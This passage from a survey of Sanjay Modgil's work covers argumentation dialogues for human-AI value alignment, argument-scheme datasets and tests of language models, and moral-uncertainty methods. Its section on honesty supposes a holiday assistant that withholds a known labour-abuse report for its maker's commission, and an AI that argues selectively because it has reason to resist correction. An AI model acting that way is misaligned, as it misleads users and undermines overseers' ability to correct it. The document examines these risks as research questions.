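There is some evidence that arguing with a program affects people. In the experiment in *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), participants became more willing to accept that their opponents had reasons for their views. Their opinions of those opponents' morality and intelligence changed less. A chatbot that used arguments was better to chat with than one that drew on Wikipedia, but it opened minds only about as well, so the arguments themselves may have contributed little. The researchers measured attitudes only immediately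 after the conversation. They also studied tolerance, whereas Modgil's proposal depends on dialogue leading to better decisions.

### How a dialogue reaches a conclusion

To take part, a program needs rules that determine what a conversation has established. In the dialogues Modgil describes, a participant can make a claim, give an argument, ask why, concede a point or withdraw one. Each side's claims and arguments go into a public record. Every move after the first replies to an earlier one, so the conversation forms a tree.

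A move is winning if nobody has attacked it or if every attack on it is losing. Suppose an engineer says that the council should close a bridge, and a councillor asks why. The question counts as an attack because it puts the burden of proof on the engineer, whose claim is now losing. The engineer replies that an inspection found cracks. That answer attacks the question, so the question is now losing and the claim is winning again. If the councillor then shows that the inspectors looked at a different bridge, the claim is losing once more.

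Participants play "logically perfectly" when they make every permitted argument that anyone could build from the public record. If they do, these scores mark a claim as winning exactly when it follows from that record in the corresponding non-monotonic logic. Researchers had proved results of this kind for several sorts of dialogue, but in 2017 Modgil had only conjectured them for dialogues in which people also argue about preferences and values, which he considers essential for ethics.

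People also argue in enthymemes, which are arguments with missing premises or a missing conclusion. In an example adapted from Modgil's, Paul says that a newspaper should not print a story about a former minister because she is no longer a public figure and the story is not in the public interest. Trevor answers, "But she's a UN envoy." The word "but" shows that Trevor is objecting, though not to what. He might mean that an envoy is a public figure, that the public has an interest in how envoys behave, or that the newspaper should print the story. A program that guessed wrong would record an attack that nobody had made, so Modgil wants the system to prompt Paul to ask Trevor what he meant.

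### From persuasion to inquiry

Modgil presented the idea again in September 2018, at a workshop in Warsaw on argumentation and philosophy, under the title *Many Kinds of Minds are Better than One*. EasyChair's *ArgPhil 2018* (2018) invited extended abstracts on ongoing research for the workshop, and in *Selected papers from the COMMA 2018 workshops*, Atkinson and Visser (2021) describe it as a showcase for work in progress. In *Logic, Argument and Dialectic*, the abstract of a talk in Vienna that December, Modgil (2018) named two challenges for his research. One was to let agents argue about conflicting values when they deliberate about ethical actions, and the other was to model reasoners with limited time, the subject of his papers with Marcello D'Agostino.

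He returned to the proposal at length with two colleagues at King's, after large language models had made it common to talk with machines. In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) argue that researchers should focus on inquiry dialogues, in which the parties reason together toward an answer. Most formal work has instead concerned persuasion, in which each side tries to win at the other's expense.

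An inquiry differs from a persuasion dialogue in its rules as well as its tone. In a persuasion dialogue, each participant builds their own arguments and is not allowed to attack them. In an inquiry, participants can build an argument together, with one supplying a premise and another the rule that leads from it to a conclusion. They may also attack their own arguments, as a doctor might when she proposes a drug and then remembers a reason against it.

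The 2024 paper is also more favourable to value learning than Modgil was in 2017, when he contrasted deliberation with learning. It discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In this framework, a machine tries to serve a person's goals without knowing exactly what they are, and keeps learning about them by observing the person, asking questions and taking instructions. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people will delegate decisions to the machine while it is still learning what they value. A dialogue about the decision at hand would let the machine work on it and learn at the same time, so deliberation would supply some of what the machine learns from.

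Their first example is a personal assistant that plans a holiday. It offers the user a week at a beach resort in Dubai or Miami, based on her budget and her tastes in landscape and weather. She prefers Miami. The assistant asks why, and she replies that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. The assistant then prepares an itinerary for Miami.

Let A be the argument for Dubai and B the argument for Miami. (The paper's explanation mixes up some labels.) Both follow the same scheme: in these circumstances, this action will achieve the goal of a holiday and so promote the value of pleasure. She can take only one holiday, so A and B attack each other, and neither has an advantage. One critical question for the scheme is whether the action would harm some other value. The user answers it with argument C, about labour practices. C defeats A, the only attacker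 of B, so C defends B and the dialogue establishes Miami as the choice.

C is an appeal to expert opinion, so the assistant could question Amnesty's authority on the subject. If the user had said only that Dubai has unethical labour practices, without citing Amnesty, C would have been an enthymeme. It would not have counted as a defeat of A until somebody supplied the evidence, and Miami would not yet have been established.

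The assistant learns more by asking "Why?" than by only observing the user's choice. A program that saw only the booking could explain it by the price, the flight or a taste for Florida, and might offer Dubai again the following year. The user's answer rules out most of these explanations, but the assistant would have to ask again to find out whether she objects to bad labour practices everywhere or only to those she has read about.

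The paper's other example is about abortion. A user says that abortion should be illegal because all humans have a right to life. The program, a "Socratic" language model, raises a woman's right to choose. The user replies that the right to life takes precedence, and the program asks why. The user's original claim does not stand until she gives a reason for that ranking. In a variation, the program asks for her view of the death penalty. She supports it, which contradicts her claim that all humans have a right to life, so she limits that right to those who have not killed.

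Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues stress that the program's role is to explore the ethical options with the user, not to persuade her. In practice, the two are hard to separate. When the discussion turns to consequences, the program offers studies showing that the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries, along with articles that discuss them. A user who received only that evidence could reasonably feel that the program was trying to persuade her. Whether a dialogue counts as inquiry depends partly on what the program brings up, which the rules about permitted moves do not determine.

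From these examples the authors derive six requirements:

- The program should choose its argument schemes and critical questions strategically at each point.
- The dialogue should lead participants to complete their enthymemes.
- There should be schemes and critical questions specifically for ethical reasoning.
- There should be others for reasoning about the arguments themselves, such as why one right outweighs another.
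- Researchers should prove that dialogues about preferences and values establish exactly the claims that the logic supports.
- Dialogues should allow moves such as exposing a contradiction, and should account for how participants change their beliefs as a result.

By 2024 there was progress on several of these. Modgil, Andreas Xydis and others had built inquiry dialogues that handle enthymemes and have the desired guarantees, but they used standard ASPIC+, in which preferences are fixed. His work with D'Agostino covered exposing contradictions, but not how beliefs should then change. His conjecture about dialogues over preferences was still unproved after seven years. The ethical schemes were still being developed, and Modgil and his co-authors hoped that language models could learn to use them.

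The examples also leave open whose values should count. The holiday affects mainly the person taking it, but a law on abortion affects millions of people who are not in the conversation. *What are human values* (2024) addresses this more directly. It describes a method in which a chatbot interviews many people about their values, then asks them which values they consider wiser in a particular context. Their answers form a "moral graph", a shared target for training AI. The graph represents a population, which a conversation with one user can't do, but it gives that user less opportunity to argue about the decision in front of her.

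### Whether the AI is honest

The formal guarantees depend on the participants being honest and putting forward everything relevant that the rules allow. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable because the aims of an inquiry are collaborative. The assumptions fit two colleagues trying to solve a problem, but people worry about alignment because they can't be sure that an AI shares their aims.

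To extend the holiday example, suppose the assistant's maker earns a commission on bookings in Miami, and the assistant has a report of labour abuses at the Miami resort but doesn't mention it. Everything either party says is true, C defeats A, and the dialogue establishes B. The user then books a hotel with the fault she was trying to avoid.

The 2024 paper allows two versions of the guarantee. In the first, the dialogue establishes what follows from the statements in the public record. This guarantee holds even if the assistant stays silent, and a separate program could check it by building all the arguments that the record supports, but it doesn't cover facts that never entered the record. In the second, the dialogue establishes what follows from everything the participants believe. The user wants this version, but it fails as soon as a participant holds something back.

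The proposal therefore suits an AI that is willing to help and doesn't yet know what people value. But the dangers Modgil began with in 2017 include an AI that has a reason to resist correction. Such an AI would also have a reason to argue selectively, and Mercier and Sperber's condition of a shared interest in the truth would not hold. A second AI could serve as a safeguard by looking for what the first has left out. Other researchers have proposed debates between AI systems before a human judge for much the same reason. This safeguard would bring back the adversarial dialogue that the 2024 paper sets aside, at least between the AIs.

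### Whether the argument changes the action

Even an honest dialogue helps only if the system acts on the result. The organ-transplant system did so automatically, because it computed its recommendation from the arguments. A language model produces both its arguments and its actions by predicting text, which does not ensure that its actions match its arguments.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they will. The study compared the values that models were supposed to follow with the values their replies expressed. Having the models deliberate first made the match worse for most of them. The researchers then built VIVALDI, a system in which several AI agents check and repair a model's reasoning, its final reply or both. Human judges preferred the repaired replies to the originals, but repairing the reply itself worked more reliably than repairing the reasoning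 alone. The study doesn't test Modgil's proposal directly, because the models deliberated without a person to argue back, but it shows that a model can have better reasons available and still fail to follow them.

A designer could restore the connection for a single decision by letting the assistant book only what the dialogue has established. The 2024 paper points toward this by describing separate components that manage the dialogue and evaluate the arguments. But it also calls for the assistant to learn from the user's ethical preferences and apply them later, outside any dialogue. Only the holidays the assistant suggests afterwards will show whether it has learned anything from the conversation about Dubai.

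## What has his work on AI ethics and alignment produced?

Modgil and two colleagues at King's have tested how well language models can tell argument schemes apart. A program that argues about ethics has to recognise which scheme a person is using, because each scheme has its own critical questions. He has also worked with Jazon Szabo on what a machine should do when ethical theories conflict.

### Recognising arguments

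In *EthiX* (2024), Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil presented a dataset of 686 arguments from 22 debates on Kialo, a moderated website where users post short arguments for and against a claim. The topics include abortion, the death penalty, vaccine mandates and whether to create artificial general intelligence.

The annotators chose a label for each argument by answering a series of either/or questions. One Kialo user, for example, wrote that legal abortion makes pregnant people healthier and safer. The annotator first supplies the missing conclusion, that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion. The argument doesn't rely on a source's opinion, and it recommends a course of action because the outcome would be good, so the annotator labels it an argument from positive consequences. The conclusion was unstated in 52% of the claims.

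The team found 45 of the 60 or so schemes in the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue, but nearly half of the 45 occurred fewer than ten times. The dataset keeps the eight most common: arguments from example (120), values (118), positive consequences (96), cause to effect (87), expert opinion (81), negative consequences (78), alternatives (56) and analogy (50).

A second annotator labelled three of the debates, which contained about 13% of the arguments. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.523, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the arguments. One argument in the abortion debate cites the war on drugs to show that prohibition doesn't work, which is both an analogy between drugs and abortion and an example supporting a general claim about prohibition. In a conversation, a program could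 reasonably ask a critical question from either scheme, so a test that accepts only one label per argument is stricter than a dialogue requires.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues then trained six language models on 70% of the arguments and tested them on another 20%. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed cases. The best model, ERNIE, scored 0.63, while the other five scored between 0.53 and 0.55 and random guessing scored 0.08. On debates it had not seen in training, ERNIE's average fell to 0.52. This drop matters for Modgil's purposes because users will raise topics nobody has prepared for.

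In the main test, the models most often mislabelled appeals to expert opinion. Someone who says that people should wear masks because the World Health Organization recommends it seems to be arguing from the good effects of masks. A holiday assistant that made this mistake would miss the user's appeal to Amnesty International and would not question Amnesty's authority.

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (2025), Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil next tested large language models, which can attempt the task without special training. They used five large models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2) and two smaller ones (Llama 3.2 and Mistral). They merged positive and negative consequences into one label, which left seven labels in total. Some prompts contained only instructions, and others added two examples of each scheme. They also tried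 adding Walton's definitions, adding descriptions written by ChatGPT, and asking the model to reason step by step.

Claude did best, scoring 0.65 when given examples and ChatGPT's descriptions. With bare instructions it scored 0.56, and asking it to reason step by step lowered that to 0.50. The best scores were 0.57 for the other large models, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.26 for Llama. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note that Claude's best score beats ERNIE's 0.63, but the comparison is rough because Claude had one fewer label to choose from. Claude's result is more impressive given that it saw only 14 examples, while ERNIE trained on several hundred.

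The models did far better on arguments that other language models had written. On a set covering four schemes, GPT-4o made no errors with some prompts, while the best score on Kialo arguments of the same four types was 0.72. The generated arguments are easy because their structure is explicit. For instance, an appeal to expert opinion begins by stating that a named doctor is an expert in neuroscience. People rarely talk like this, so the Kialo score better indicates how a model would do in conversation.

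All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The study also tested only whether a model could name the scheme, not whether it would then ask a good critical question, which the team left for later work.

Both studies received funding from the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence. According to King's College London, the centre brings together researchers from King's and Imperial College London and offers a four-year doctoral programme. It focuses on model-based AI, which, like Modgil's argumentation systems, reasons from explicit representations of a problem. The centre's director wrote a doctoral thesis on inquiry dialogues, the type of dialogue that Modgil and his colleagues now recommend for people and AI.

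### Models that reason alone

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, the May 2026 study by a separate group, raised the doubt about whether models act on their own reasoning. The researchers created 4,941 requests for advice by having GPT-4o rewrite 1,194 scenarios from six existing datasets to bring out different values without naming any.

For each scenario, a model first said whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then gave advice in two ways, once immediately and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. Another pair of models judged which values each reply expressed, and the researchers calculated how well these matched the values the model had stated. Four models went through the same 500 scenarios, with these results:

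| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Random answers would score about 0.3. Reasoning lowered the match for three models and raised it slightly for Gemini. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. Repairing GPT-4o's immediate replies raised its score from 0.451 to as much as 0.577. Repairing only its reasoning raised the score for reasoned replies from 0.432 to 0.444. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the repair system and the final scoring used the same method to detect values.

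A lower match can be justified. Someone who thinks a problem through may have good reason to depart from what they first said, and an adviser may consider ambition and rightly decide that it is irrelevant. Both count as a loss of alignment in the study, yet Modgil wants dialogue partly because it leads people to revise their views.

The models also reasoned alone rather than in dialogue with a person. Mercier and Sperber's theory suggests that reasoning alone would achieve little, although the theory is about people, not models.

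### When an unlikely theory decides

Dialogue may also leave an ethical disagreement unresolved, and a machine that has to act then needs a way to combine the remaining views. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty often propose maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each ethical theory assigns every available action a number, its choiceworthiness. The decision-maker multiplies that number by their credence in the theory, meaning how likely they think it is to be right, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. In AI research, credence can also stand for the share of a population that supports the theory.

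Suppose someone is 99% confident in a theory that rates an act at +10 and 1% confident in a theory that rates it at −10,000. The act's expected choiceworthiness is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −90.1. If doing nothing scores zero, the person should do nothing, even though the act is better under the theory they are almost certain is true. The problem of an unlikely theory determining the choice because its numbers are so large is called fanaticism.

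Modgil co-authored *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Criado and colleagues, 2024), which aims to give the first mathematical definition of fanaticism. The paper treats the choice among moral theories as a problem of social welfare, in which a rule turns many individuals' evaluations into one collective ranking. A rule that lets a tiny minority dictate the result fails if the purpose is to give several moral perspectives a fair say. The paper proposes two rules that avoid this. One ranks actions by a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme ratings, and the other ranks them by the median rating.

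In the example, trimming 5% of the credence from each end removes the hostile theory, and the act scores +10. The median is also +10, because the middle of the credence falls within the theory held at 99%.

Both remedies have drawbacks. If the credence in the hostile theory rises from 1% to 6%, one percentage point remains after trimming, and the act's score falls to about −101. Trimming therefore raises the credence a minority theory needs to dominate, and someone has to choose that threshold. A minority theory needs much more credence to dominate the median, but the median doesn't reflect how much is at stake. If 51% of the credence lies with a theory that rates an act at +1 and 49% with a theory on which it is an atrocity, the median is still +1.

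How much this matters depends on whether the credences represent the share of people who hold each view or one person's uncertainty. A society has reason to stop 1% of its members from overruling everyone else, but a person who thinks there is a 1% chance that an act is monstrous may sensibly refuse to do it, just as people insure their houses against unlikely fires.

### Weights that depend on the situation

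In a follow-up paper, *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) question the credences themselves. They point out that researchers usually elicit people's moral views with simplified dilemmas in which the consequences are known. A machine in use often has to guess the consequences, and its guesses matter more to some moral theories than to others. King's College London lists the paper as submitted to a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, and it appeared as a preprint in June 2026.

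Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save only one of two rooms. One holds scarce insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade continues, and the other holds an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall well-being, favours saving the insulin if the blockade will last. With little time and computing power, FROBO predicts that it will, but a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. A deontological rule to fight the fire wherever someone is in immediate danger favours saving the patient, and FROBO can apply it without predicting how long the blockade will last.

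The credences start at 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Szabo and Modgil then score how well each theory copes with the robot's limits when evaluating each room. Utilitarianism scores 0.1 for the left room, and every other combination of theory and room scores 1. One of their methods multiplies each credence by its score and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the left room, the products are 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. A more cautious method takes the smaller of the credence and the score before rescaling, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

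The left room is worth 1 and the right room 0 under utilitarianism, and 0 and 3 respectively under deontology. With the cautious method, the left room scores 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. The original credences lead to the same choice, with scores of 0.6 and 1.2. The adjustment would change the decision if the insulin in the left room were worth 3 under utilitarianism. The left room would then score 1.8 before the adjustment and 0.6 after it, while the right room would score 1.2 both times.

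Szabo and Modgil discuss other circumstances that should shift the weights. Rules deserve less weight in situations that their writers did not foresee. New options can also shift the weights. For example, people in a simulation might say that a self-driving car in a tunnel should crash into the wall, killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. But if the real tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, with some risk of injury to the passenger and one pedestrian, morality may not require sacrificing the passenger.

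Letting the weights differ between actions has a strange result when FROBO's two theories are both forms of utilitarianism. An act utilitarian calculates the consequences of each action, while a two-level utilitarian normally follows rules and calculates only when they fail.

| Theory | Weight, left room | Rating, left room | Weight, right room | Rating, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
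| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rate the left room higher, but the right room has the higher total. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking should too. Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can violate the principle with either of their adjustment methods. More generally, this can happen whenever the context can push the credences to any values and a shift in credence can make one theory's high rating of an action outweigh another theory's low rating of the alternative.

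They argue this is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but men had a higher overall admission rate because more women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. In the robot's case, most of the weight for the right room falls on the theory that rates both rooms highly.

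The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the robot should go right. At Berkeley, the departmental figures were the better guide to how departments treated women, which by analogy would favour the ranking that both theories share. The result also depends on where each theory puts its zero. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's ratings leaves its preference for the left room unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, so the robot goes left instead. With a single set of weights for both rooms, the same subtraction would not change the robot's choice. The method therefore needs a reason to treat one zero point as correct.

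For future work, Szabo and Modgil suggest gathering richer ethical information through structured dialogue and argument. A person's explanation of why they would save the patient gives a machine more information than a credence of 0.4.

Modgil has also worked on whose ethics machines should follow. *Embodied AI at the Margins* (2025), by Ghoshal, Brandão and colleagues including Modgil, examines seven major ethical standards for AI and questions whether their largely Western assumptions suit robots in the Global South. It offers guidance on collecting data, designing tasks and deploying robots in ways that reduce imbalances of power. The same question applies to *EthiX*, whose creators acknowledge that its debates may mostly reflect the concerns of parts of the Western world.

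### Regulation and public talks

Modgil has proposed an interdisciplinary body, which he calls SAGE-AI, to help shape AI regulation. The name appears to refer to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, the experts who advised the British government during the Covid-19 pandemic. King's College London lists a short video and an opinion piece on the proposal. His staff profile lists, without dates, a two-part article in a series called *Reimagining AI Futures*. In the first part, he discusses how such a body could balance over-regulation against under-regulation, and warns of an "information apocalypse" if AI goes unregulated. In the second, he looks at longer-term effects of AI that the body could address.

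His public talks cover a wider range of subjects than his papers. At the 2024 King's Festival of AI he presented *Can, Will and Should Machines be Conscious*, but the university's listing does not include his answers to those three questions. King's lists other talks without a year, including one on AI, cognitive biases and well-being at a Festival of Disruptive Thinking and another on AI, ethics and well-being at the King's International School for Government. He also joined a panel on the ethics of AI for the university's alumni and another on AI ethics and regulation at the Science Gallery.
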